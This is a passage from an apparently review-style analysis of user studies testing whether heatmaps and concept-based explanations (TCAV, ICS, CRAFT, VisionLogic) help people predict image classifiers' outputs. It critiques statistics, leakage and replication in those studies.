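| Seeing predictions only | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. At the end, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's final ratings were also lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations.

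Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth. Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the illusion can arise. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a request that contradicted this. Some remembered partial patterns, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but overlooked the effect of another feature such as gender. The participants could follow the explanation of a single request but struggled to judge how typical it was.

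The size of the illusion is uncertain, because the online group's ratings fell only after people saw their scores, and anyone who gets fewer than three questions out of eight right is likely to feel less sure. The study also had no group that answered the questions without explanations. Even so, it shows that the ratings people give straight after seeing explanations are a poor measure of understanding. Similarly, Baer and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the participants with the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group's average score was 52.5 per cent, barely better than guessing.

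Researchers still rely on such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand a model's decision. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding when a language model added written explanations to the pictures.

### Why weak heatmaps are not evidence for concept lists

Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that people can't understand an image classifier well from explanations of single images alone. They urge researchers to combine heatmaps with class-level measures, such as how much a visible nose matters to the prediction "cat". They cite the concept scores of Kim and colleagues as a step in this direction. The proposal is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it, because neither gave participants a class-level explanation.

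A concept list would remove some of the difficulties, because it names the property and summarises many more photographs than a person could examine. But someone who has read "legs matter for horse" still has to decide whether half-hidden legs in a new photograph are enough, and what the network will do when other features count against "horse". The list also might not correct people's assumption that the network will be right. Most people already expect a horse classifier to rely on legs, and they could go on predicting "horse" whenever they see a horse. Like a heatmap, the list can also be wrong about the network.

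Heatmaps can help more than the caption experiment suggests. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which included a comparison without explanations. Of these 47, 55 per cent reported a benefit, 70 per cent no effect and 30 per cent harm (many studies had more than one result). The evidence of benefit was most consistent when people were looking for bugs or biases in a model, the kind of task that the workers in the caption experiment failed. Colin and colleagues, for example, found that heatmaps helped people predict the mistakes of a biased classifier. A class-level explanation therefore has to do better than heatmaps that help, because doing better than the ones in the caption experiment would prove little.

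The review also covers 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other types of explanation, and the heatmaps did worse in 76 per cent of them. Müller excluded class-level explanations from the review, so the alternatives that did better were mostly improved or supplemented ways of explaining single predictions, and their success is not evidence for concept lists.

Giving people a second explanation may not undo what they concluded from the first. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of single credit decisions. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, participants often made up a plausible answer without realising it. Further explanations, on a dashboard or from a chatbot, did not reliably correct them. The researchers then built a chatbot that first told people why the explanation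 they had seen couldn't support their conclusion, then offered another one. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made them significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

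## Predicting a zebra classifier from concept scores

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested whether class-level explanations help people predict the output of a network that recognises zebras. One group saw no explanation, one saw concept scores for the zebra class as a whole, and one saw those scores plus separate scores for each test photograph. The class-level scores alone didn't help, but people who saw both kinds did much better. The scores came from a new method the researchers developed after finding that TCAV can give a high score to a concept the network doesn't use.

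### A perfect score for an unused concept

TCAV can rate a concept as significant even when the network barely uses it. Schrouff and colleagues found this in a small network that tells vertical bars from horizontal ones. The pictures, in which each bar is red or green, come from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* by Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019). When colour is unrelated to the label, the network learns to ignore it almost completely. Changing the colour of the bars moved the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers.

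A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose its last layer before the output has two activations, one that tracks orientation and one that tracks colour, and the class score for "vertical" is three times the orientation activation. To test the concept "green", the analyst takes three steps:

1. Find the concept vector that separates green bars from red ones. The ideal vector is (0, 1), but with a limited sample of pictures the analyst gets (0.02, 0.9998).
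2. Calculate how fast the class score rises in that direction, which is 3 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.9998 = 0.06.
3. Count the share of vertical-bar pictures for which this number is positive. It is 0.06 for all of them, so the TCAV score is 1.

The vector for orientation is (1, 0), which gives a rate of 3 and also a TCAV score of 1. A slightly different sample of pictures might have tilted the colour vector the other way, to (−0.02, 0.9998), and the colour score would have been 0.

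Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved in *E-TCAV* that the score at a layer must be 0 or 1 whenever the rest of the network only computes a weighted sum of that layer's activations. This is true of the second-to-last layer in many standard image classifiers.

The repeated runs that Kim and colleagues recommend don't reliably solve the problem. If the vector always tilts the same way, every run gives the same score and the concept passes the significance test, however small its influence. If the tilt varies, the score jumps between 0 and 1, as Schrouff and colleagues observed for irrelevant concepts. A larger sample makes the concept vector more accurate, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues show in *α-TCAV* (2026) that the sign for a truly neutral concept is still equally likely to be positive or negative. They propose counting a rate close to zero as about half a vote.

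These jumps may explain a disagreement with Goyal and colleagues, who reported that TCAV gave colour zero importance when both colours were equally common in each class. But they got a score of 1 for colour when 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green, although the network still ignored colour. In that case, a vector that separates green from red can also point towards "vertical". *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of concept vectors, whose scores include the influence of correlated concepts. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this weakness because it uses the same vectors.

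### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

The new method, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), measures how much a concept contributed to one prediction. It adapts integrated gradients, a method for making heatmaps, which compares a picture with an uninformative baseline such as a plain white image. If *a* stands for the picture's activations, *a′* for the baseline's, *v* for the concept vector and *p* for the predicted probability of the class, then

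ICS = ((a − a′) · v) × ∫₀¹ ∇p(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

The part before the integral is the distance from the baseline to the picture in the concept's direction. The integral is the average rate at which the probability rises in that direction on the way from the baseline to the picture. Averaging the scores over many pictures of a class gives a class-level explanation.

For the last layer of a two-class network, with the nearest point where *p* is 0.5 as the baseline, the formula reduces to

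ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the concept vector and the network's output weights. If the simplified network is almost certain that a bar is vertical, orientation scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and colour scores 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002. Schrouff and colleagues obtained a similar pattern from the real network, with orientation scores near 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones, and colour scores near zero.

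ICS can also rank concepts that TCAV scores equally. For "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, while ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. The players' perceived gender and race scored 0.85 and 0.91 with TCAV, but their ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

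The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and a supposedly uninformative picture may not be neutral. The bar network, for example, classified a plain white image as a vertical bar with full confidence. ICS also needs accurate concept vectors, because errors in their direction push the scores towards zero. When the researchers cut the number of training pictures from 30 per activation to 0.1, the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45 to 15 percentage points.

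### The zebra experiment

The participants were 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, out of 110 who had expressed interest. For each of 40 photographs from the internet, they said whether they would label it "zebra" and whether they expected the network to do so. The photographs included many odd cases, such as a zebra with polka dots and a donkey-zebra cross.

All participants learned that the network chose among 1,000 classes and recognised 92 per cent of the zebras in a standard collection. They also saw some training pictures and three zebra photographs with the network's predictions, two right and one wrong. The 27 people in the group without explanations received only this information.

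The 28 people in the class-level group also saw a chart of ICS scores across many zebra pictures for six concepts: animal, stripes, savannah, four legs, horse shape and black-and-white colouring. The chart included scores for random concepts, in grey, for comparison. A written summary explained that the network relied mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes, that grassy backgrounds also counted towards "zebra", and that four legs counted a little. The chart stayed on screen during the test. The remaining 23 people saw the same material, plus a chart of each test photograph's own six scores.

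The table shows the share of the network's outputs that each group predicted correctly. Schrouff and colleagues gave a photograph a human label if at least 80 per cent of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra.

| Photographs | No explanation | Class-level scores | Class-level and per-image scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network matched the human label (19) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
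| Network contradicted the human label (11) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| No agreed human label (10) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

People with class-level scores did slightly worse than those with no explanation (p = 0.03), but the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for the three possible comparisons between groups raises the p-value to 0.09, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that class-level scores hurt performance.

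The evidence is weaker still because the figures for the group without explanations are inconsistent. Its overall accuracy of 0.69 is higher than its accuracy on any of the three sets of photographs, which is impossible if those sets make up the whole test. Weighting the sets by size gives 0.66 for no explanation, 0.65 for class-level scores and 0.78 for both kinds together. With these figures, the harm from class-level scores nearly disappears, but there is still no sign of a benefit. Given how much individual results varied, class-level scores are unlikely to raise accuracy on these photographs by more than about one in 40.

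The per-image scores helped most when the network was right. On the 11 photographs it got wrong, the improvement from 0.68 to 0.74 wasn't statistically significant. Even without explanations, people predicted the network's mistakes about as well as its correct answers, unlike participants in the cat-and-horse experiment, who tended to assume the network would be right. This may be partly because the instructions warned that the network might miss distant zebras or zebras among other species.

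Participants with per-image scores also agreed with one another more about what the network would do. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.60 in this group, compared with 0.35 for people without explanations and 0.28 for people with class-level scores. The three groups had similar levels of agreement about whether the photographs really showed zebras, with kappas of 0.57 to 0.63.

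Differences in expertise don't explain why the group with both kinds of scores predicted better than the group without explanations. Its members rated their knowledge of interpretability lower, at 1.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, against 1.8 for the group without explanations. Schrouff and colleagues report no significant difference between these ratings, although a standard test on the averages gives p of about 0.001.

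### Reading the answer off the chart

The per-image scores came from the same photographs whose outputs participants had to predict. In 2020, Hase and Bansal had criticised three earlier studies for using the same items for explanation and testing. In the two-class formula, cos²θ is never negative, so every concept's score has the same sign as *p* − 0.5. In the simplified bar network, colour's score is about 0.0002 for a vertical bar and −0.0002 for a horizontal one. A participant could therefore predict every output correctly by checking whether the colour score is positive, even though the network doesn't use colour.

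The zebra network has 1,000 classes, so this formula doesn't apply to it. Schrouff and colleagues derive another for networks with many classes, using a baseline that subtracts an amount λ of the concept from the photograph's activations:

ICS = p(a) − p(a − λv)

The path from this baseline to the photograph runs only in the direction of the concept, so the whole change in probability is due to the concept. If the zebra probability is 0.95, and falls to 0.40 when stripes are removed, then stripes score 0.55. A probability can't be negative, so no concept can score more than the zebra probability. A score of 0.55 therefore guarantees that the network predicts "zebra". Scores near zero are less conclusive, because the network may still confidently predict "zebra" after any single concept is removed.

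The charts in the experiment probably used a white image as the baseline, like the paper's other zebra results, so neither short formula gives their exact values. The charts may still have revealed the prediction. The zebra probability can change only very slowly where it is close to zero, so if it stays there from the baseline to the photograph, all six scores will be close to zero too. In the paper's sample question about the donkey-zebra cross, every concept scored zero and the network didn't predict "zebra", which fits this pattern. Participants could have answered "yes" when some scores stood out above the grey distributions and "no" when none did, without considering what the concepts meant. They were told in the instructions that a positive score made "zebra" more likely, which encouraged part of this strategy.

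If the charts did leak the predictions, participants didn't take full advantage, since they still got 18 per cent wrong. Some were unsure whether scores near zero meant "not zebra", and the researchers suggest that this doubt limited the improvement on the network's mistakes. The higher agreement within the group is compatible with leakage, because people who read the same charts in the same way will give the same answers, but we would also expect it if the scores had taught participants how the network works.

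Another group that saw the charts without the photographs could have shown how much the charts alone gave away about the classifier's answers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* uses this kind of check for written explanations, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether the adjustment works when explanations leak the answer trivially, for instance by ending with a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other. *Evaluating Explanations* and *ConSim* (2025) both avoid the problem by withholding explanations during the test.

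Leakage can't have affected the comparison between class-level scores and no explanation, because the class-level chart never changed. That comparison found no benefit.

We also can't tell how much the class-level scores contributed to the 0.82, because no group saw per-image scores alone. Some participants reported combining the two, for example by giving a photograph's "animal" score more weight than its "colour" score because "animal" mattered more for the class. If many people did this successfully, class-level scores may help people interpret per-image ones. But people who saw only per-image scores might have done just as well.

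### Were the photographs too difficult?

Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the experiment may not have been a suitable test of class-level explanations, because participants had to judge individual photographs, many of them edge cases. This objection is reasonable because the class-level scores described averages over zebra pictures. Participants couldn't use them to determine whether a zebra with polka dots had enough of the right features, or whether another class would fit a striped bird better.

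The network recognises 92 per cent of zebras in the standard collection, so anyone who predicted "zebra" for every ordinary photograph of a zebra would have been right about 92 per cent of the time without an explanation. Harder photographs leave more room for an explanation to help.

Participants also learned little from the class-level scores that they wouldn't have guessed. Most people, especially those who work in machine learning, would expect a zebra classifier to rely on animals and stripes. The influence of grassy backgrounds is less obvious, but the paper gives no separate results for zebras photographed away from grass, where knowing about that influence should have helped most.

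## Learning rules for wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues' benchmark uses three image classifiers. One distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background, a rule that few people would guess. On that task, people who had seen only class-level concepts correctly predicted 85 per cent of the outputs, compared with 62 per cent for people who had seen no explanation. This is the largest benefit found in any experiment described so far. However, the best heatmap did almost as well, and the concepts helped less with leaves and not at all with foxes.

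### Three classifiers and 21 questions

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied one classifier and saw one kind of explanation, or none.

For the wolf task, the researchers deliberately trained an older network, InceptionV1, on a biased set of photographs so that it relied on snow or grass rather than the animal. They showed equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so a participant who just named the animal would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

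The leaf classifier separates two plant families, Betulaceae (which includes birches) and Celastraceae. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by overall shape, so participants had to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The researchers didn't adjust for prior knowledge, since few of the workers would know any botany.

The fox task uses ResNet50, a standard image classifier that often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. Half the predictions were again wrong, but this time the researchers hadn't planted a bias, so nobody knew in advance what caused the errors.

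After a practice session and a quiz on the instructions, participants completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five photographs with the network's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation of each prediction. They then predicted the network's output for seven new photographs without explanations, and could look back at the first five. An extra question repeated one of those five, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong.

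Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. One group, the example baseline, saw only photographs and predictions. Six saw different kinds of heatmap. The control group saw a map of the areas that naturally catch the eye, which software can produce without using the network.

### The Utility score

For a given number of study photographs, Colin and colleagues define Utility as:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

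Here *f(x)* is the network's output for a new photograph *x*. A person who has studied *K* photographs with explanations predicts ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x), and a person who has studied the same photographs without explanations predicts ψ⁽⁰⁾(x). A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

The paper defines the overall Utility as the area under the curve of these ratios, but its published scores match a simpler calculation, the average accuracy over the three rounds divided by the baseline average. On the wolf task, the baseline group, who saw no explanations, scored 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent, an average of 61.6 per cent, or about 13 of the 21 questions. A later group, who saw the full version of a concept method called CRAFT, scored 90.6, 97.3 and 95.5 per cent, an average of 94.5 per cent, or about 20 questions. Their Utility is 94.5 / 61.6, or 1.53.

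Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare because the highest possible score depends on the baseline. Perfect accuracy would give a score of 1.62 for wolves but only 1.33 for leaves, where the baseline group already scored 75.2 per cent.

### Which heatmaps helped

On the wolf task, three of the six heatmap methods reliably improved people's predictions. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, scored highest at 1.34. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, scored 1.22. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several slightly altered copies of the picture, scored 1.20.

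SmoothGrad helped again on the leaf task. This time the other two methods with a reliable benefit were integrated gradients and Saliency, which maps how much the class score responds to each pixel. All three scored between 1.11 and 1.13. Saliency had been one of the two worst methods for wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit coarse features, such as a snowy background, while fine maps suit details such as the veins of a leaf. None of the six methods helped with foxes.

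Someone investigating an unfamiliar network wouldn't know which of these maps to choose. Standard faithfulness measures wouldn't help, because some of the methods that scored highest on them were the least useful to people on the wolf and leaf tasks.

### How CRAFT finds concepts

Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps failed on the fox task because they don't show what the network finds in the regions they highlight. Members of the same research group then developed CRAFT to supply this information. *CRAFT* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". The method traced the mistake to the concepts of dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

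CRAFT starts with all the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. It cuts them into crops, enlarges each crop to the size the network expects, and records the activations at one layer. These form a table *A*, with one row per crop. The method then looks for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce *A* when multiplied together:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* lists how strongly each concept is present in one crop. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can add to one another but cannot cancel out. This procedure is called non-negative matrix factorisation.

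Suppose a layer has three activations and the method has found a snow vector (2, 0, 1) and a fur vector (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (1, 3, 1.5) is half the snow vector plus the fur vector. ACE, which sorts image pieces into clusters, would have to assign this crop to a single concept.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared factorisation with clustering on ResNet50. Factorisation reproduced the activations more accurately, with a relative error of 0.57 against 0.66 for clustering. But clustering found more consistent concepts when the researchers repeated it on different subsets of the pictures, with an instability score of 0.08 against 0.14 for factorisation.

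To find out how much each concept matters, CRAFT multiplies the concept strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. The importance of a concept is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here *Y* is the network's output and *Mᵢ* is the random multiplier for concept *i*. The numerator is how much *Y* varies, on average, when only concept *i* can change. Suppose a crop has one unit each of snow and fur. If the class score is twice the snow plus the fur, snow gets an index of 0.8 and fur gets 0.2. If the score is the product of the two, each gets 0.57. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect of snow and fur.

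Unlike a TCAV score, the Sobol index measures the size of a concept's effect. On more than 100,000 photographs, adding concepts in order of Sobol index raised the class score faster than adding them in order of TCAV score. However, the index has no sign, so readers can't tell from a high value whether a concept counts for the class or against it.

The full method also produces a heatmap for each concept by calculating how each pixel of a photograph affects the concept's strength. For the class "chain saw", one map might mark the blade and another the tree trunk. Readers therefore get a class-level explanation, which ranks the concepts and illustrates them with example crops, and a per-example explanation, which shows where each concept appears.

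### Splitting concepts into sub-concepts

A concept from a late layer can mix several things, since the network increasingly merges pictures of the same class. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that show it most strongly and factorises those crops again using an earlier layer. A concept for parachutes, for example, might split into three more specific ones.

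The researchers tested these sub-concepts separately from the Utility benchmark, with 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who didn't. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The machine-learning group succeeded 70.2 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 74.8 per cent with sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The other group improved from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent (p = 0.043).

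Participants also saw a crop with its original concept and its sub-concept, and said which group it fit better. Both audiences chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. This result is less informative, because a crop will nearly always look more like the narrower group of similar crops it belongs to. Participants didn't have to predict the network's output in either test, so we don't know whether sub-concepts would have helped them do so.

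### Concepts against heatmaps

*CRAFT* ran the benchmark with three new groups for each task. One saw ACE's concepts, one saw CRAFT's concepts without heatmaps, and one saw CRAFT's concepts with a heatmap for each. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds, with the Utility score in brackets. The best heatmap method was Grad-CAM for wolves, SmoothGrad for leaves and Saliency for foxes.

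| Explanation during training | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Control map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Best of six heatmaps | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

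For wolves, CRAFT's concepts alone led to about five more correct answers out of 21 than examples alone, but only half an answer more than Grad-CAM. The comparison with Grad-CAM slightly favours heatmaps, because Grad-CAM was picked after the fact as the best of six methods. The average heatmap scored 1.17 for wolves and 1.10 for leaves. CRAFT's concepts beat that average on both tasks, though only slightly for leaves.

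Adding heatmaps to the concepts led to another two correct answers for wolves. Nobody saw an explanation of a test photograph, so leaked predictions can't directly explain this improvement the way they might in the zebra experiment. But no group saw the concept heatmaps without the class-level concepts, so we can't tell whether people needed both.

On the leaf task, the CRAFT and best-heatmap groups all averaged about two more correct answers than the baseline group. Their averages differed from one another by at most about a third of an answer.

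### Later recruits and missing error bars

*CRAFT* reports the same figures as Colin and colleagues for the baseline, control and heatmap groups, and lists new participants only for the concept groups. It therefore compares newly recruited people with participants from the earlier study. Colin and colleagues intended the benchmark to work this way, so that others could test a new method without repeating the whole experiment. This saves money, but the two sets of participants may have differed in ways that affected their scores.

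Both studies accepted workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification. Other workers needed an approval rate above 98 per cent and a minimum number of completed tasks, which was 10,000 for Colin and colleagues and 5,000 for the later study. The later study had no new baseline group, so we can't tell whether, given no explanation, its workers would have done better or worse than the earlier ones.

The concept groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people each. For wolves, the paper reports 84 participants in total, but its three groups add up to 76. The paper calls the improvement on two of the three tasks significant but gives no significance test or margin of error for any Utility score.

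Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the wolf task in *VisionLogic* and found that individual scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If scores varied as much in the earlier studies, the margin of error for a difference between two groups was roughly 10 to 12 points.

By this standard, the 23-point advantage of CRAFT's concepts over no explanation on the wolf task is too large to put down to chance, but their 2-point advantage over Grad-CAM is well within the margin. The full method's 12-point advantage over Grad-CAM is just outside the margin, and its 10-point advantage over concepts alone is about the same size as the margin. The comparison between the full method and concepts alone is sounder in one respect than those with heatmaps, because both groups belonged to the later study. The same is true of the comparison between CRAFT's concepts and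 ACE's, which differed by 14 points.

### Why wolves but not foxes

Participants can answer nearly every question on the wolf task with a single rule that matches each background to a label. They can ignore the animal, and anyone can recognise snow in a new photograph. The rule also corrects most people's mistaken assumption that a wolf classifier relies on the wolf. Participants rarely discovered the rule from examples alone. After studying 15 photographs, the baseline group still predicted only 63 per cent of the outputs correctly. Participants therefore had more to learn from class-level concepts here than in the zebra experiment.

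Heatmaps work well for the same reason. If Grad-CAM repeatedly highlights the ground and leaves the animal dark, viewers can tell that the background matters without being given a concept. A list of concepts should have a larger advantage over heatmaps when the highlighted region could matter in several ways, as it could on the fox task.

Colin and colleagues tested whether this ambiguity could explain why heatmaps failed with foxes. They measured how similar the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes looked, using software that approximates human judgements of similarity. The scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. The researchers suggest that heatmaps stop being useful once the regions look too similar.

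However, the leaf results don't fit a simple threshold. Integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 on that task, at least as high as any method's score for foxes, but it still improved people's predictions.

The results for concepts are a bigger problem for this explanation. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that covers the development of CRAFT, Fel (2024) presents concepts as a response to the possibility that heatmaps fail because they don't show what the network detects. If that were the main obstacle for foxes, CRAFT's concepts should have helped. Instead, people who saw them correctly predicted about 53 per cent of the outputs, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only examples.

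One possible reason is that CRAFT's concepts don't specify the relevant property either. People can see from crops of fox ears that ears matter, but they still have to work out what about the ears the network responds to. Crops of snow leave less to work out, because the relevant property is practically the snow itself.

People may also need to know how the concepts combine. Both kinds of fox have ears, fur and a snout, so the prediction may depend on small differences in how strongly each concept is present. The Sobol index averages over many pictures of a class and doesn't show whether a concept makes the prediction more or less likely. Participants can't use it to work out when one feature will outweigh another in a particular photograph.

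The fox task also requires people to anticipate errors, which is harder than making sense of an error they already know about. The concepts of dirt and ski pants plausibly explain why the network called an astronaut a shovel. But someone who knew about both concepts beforehand might not have guessed that the network would choose "shovel" from its 1,000 possible labels. The fox task offers only two labels, but participants have to identify the mistakes among photographs of similar animals.

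It is less clear whether the concepts made people worse at predicting the fox classifier. The 7-point drop for CRAFT's concepts is close to what chance could produce in groups of this size, and the control map also lowered accuracy, by 4 points. All three concept groups came from the later study, so a difference between the two sets of workers could have contributed to the drop.

The 13-point drop with ACE's concepts is harder to dismiss. Concepts that describe the animal may encourage people to name the fox correctly instead of looking for patterns in the network's mistakes. People using that strategy would score 50 per cent, close to the concept groups' scores. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found a similar problem in psychology experiments, where trying to explain a pattern made it harder for people to learn the exceptions.

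### A rerun without the benefit

The rerun by Geng and colleagues produced very different results for CRAFT. They recruited 531 people through Prolific, another online platform, and analysed the answers of the 465 who passed the checks. Unlike the *CRAFT* researchers, they also recruited new baseline and control groups. They replaced the leaf photographs, which were no longer available, with photographs of otters and beavers. Participants studied 5, 10 and 15 photographs in the three rounds, instead of five each time.

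The study compared ACE and CRAFT with the researchers' own method, VisionLogic. For each photograph, VisionLogic ranks the last-layer activations by their contribution to the network's prediction and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that reproduce it. It then blurs parts of the photograph until one of these activations falls below a threshold, and draws a box around the part that caused the drop.

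| Explanation during training | Wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% (1.00) | 89.0% (1.00) | 85.7% (1.00) |
| Control map | 63.0% (0.92) | 88.8% (1.00) | 79.7% (0.93) |
| ACE | 68.7% (1.01) | 85.5% (0.96) | 80.0% (0.93) |
| CRAFT | 60.5% (0.89) | 89.4% (1.00) | 78.5% (0.92) |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% (1.25) | 98.1% (1.10) | 83.8% (0.98) |

CRAFT's Utility for wolves fell from 1.53 to 0.89. The change in baseline explains only part of the drop, because dividing the original group's accuracy by the new baseline would still give 1.39. In the rerun, people with CRAFT explanations scored 8 points lower than people without explanations, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This result is compatible with no effect or a benefit of about 2 points, but not with a benefit near the original 33 points.

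The way Geng and colleagues displayed the explanations may explain the result. They showed all three methods as boxes on the training photographs so that differences in appearance wouldn't affect the comparison. But the original CRAFT groups saw collections of crops illustrating each concept, and the full version added detailed heatmaps. A box around part of a snowy field may not convey "snow" as clearly as a dozen crops of snow from different pictures. If so, the rerun shows how much CRAFT depends on its presentation and provides little evidence about its concepts.

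The photographs may also have differed in difficulty. People without explanations predicted 86 per cent of the fox classifier's outputs in the rerun, compared with 60 per cent in the original experiment. Such a high score would be unlikely if naming the animal correctly still predicted only 50 per cent of the outputs, so the network was probably right about more of the new photographs. Otters and beavers are also much more familiar than the two families of leaves, so the second task is a poor substitute for learning an expert's strategy.

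Geng and colleagues report fuller statistics than *CRAFT*. Many participants scored close to 100 per cent, so they used tests that don't assume a bell-shaped distribution. They also corrected for the number of comparisons. VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation for wolves (p = 0.03). For otters and beavers, it did better than ACE and CRAFT, but its advantage over no explanation wasn't significant (p = 0.16). The five groups didn't differ significantly for foxes.

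In both studies, the researchers' own method produced the best explanation on the wolf task. They may have unintentionally favoured it, because they knew better how to present it or chose settings that suited it. *ConSim* also uses the benchmark's procedure, but with language models as the participants.

The boxes in the rerun explained individual training photographs, so even VisionLogic's success is evidence for a form of per-example explanation. Geng and colleagues didn't include a group that saw only class-level concepts. CRAFT's concepts scored 1.38 on the wolf task, the clearest benefit of a class-level explanation in the benchmark, but that score is still based on results from 22 people.

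## Finding known biases in a classifier of invented animals

Nobody knew which properties the fox classifier relied on, so the researchers couldn't check what participants had learned about it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training a network on pictures of two invented animals, whose properties they could control one by one. When asked to identify the network's biases, people who saw only images sorted by the network's score answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, while those who saw automatically found concepts answered about 32 per cent correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

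### Peeky and Stretchy

A program called Two4Two draws the animals. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) introduced it in *Two4Two* because people bring prior knowledge to pictures of familiar things. In the cat-and-horse experiment, for example, some participants reasoned about riding equipment. Pasting familiar objects onto new backgrounds creates a different problem, since a dog in a bamboo forest makes it obvious that the background matters. Schüßler (spelled Schuessler in his papers) reports in his dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, that the team also tried photographs of faces, but participants' knowledge of faces influenced their reasoning there too.

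The two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each consist of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always sticks out, and the other pair slides along the spine, from 0 (tucked in) to 1 (stretched out). Peeky's leg position is 0.52 or below, and Stretchy's is 0.48 or above. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two are equally likely, so leg position can't distinguish them, which encourages a network to use other clues.

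Sixt and colleagues linked two other features to the class, colour and block shape. Where the two classes overlap in leg position, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps to tell them apart when the legs don't. Further from the overlap, the link between colour and class gradually disappears. Block shape ranges from cubes to spheres. Animals whose legs clearly mark them as Peekies have mostly cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies have mostly round ones, but shape is random for leg positions between 0.45 and 0.55. Shape therefore adds no information beyond leg position, though the network may use it anyway. Background colour and posture (how the animal bends and turns) have no link to the class.

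### Changing one attribute at a time

A network may not learn every bias in its training pictures. To find out which ones this network had learned, the researchers redrew pictures with one attribute changed and compared the network's outputs for the two versions.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
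| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
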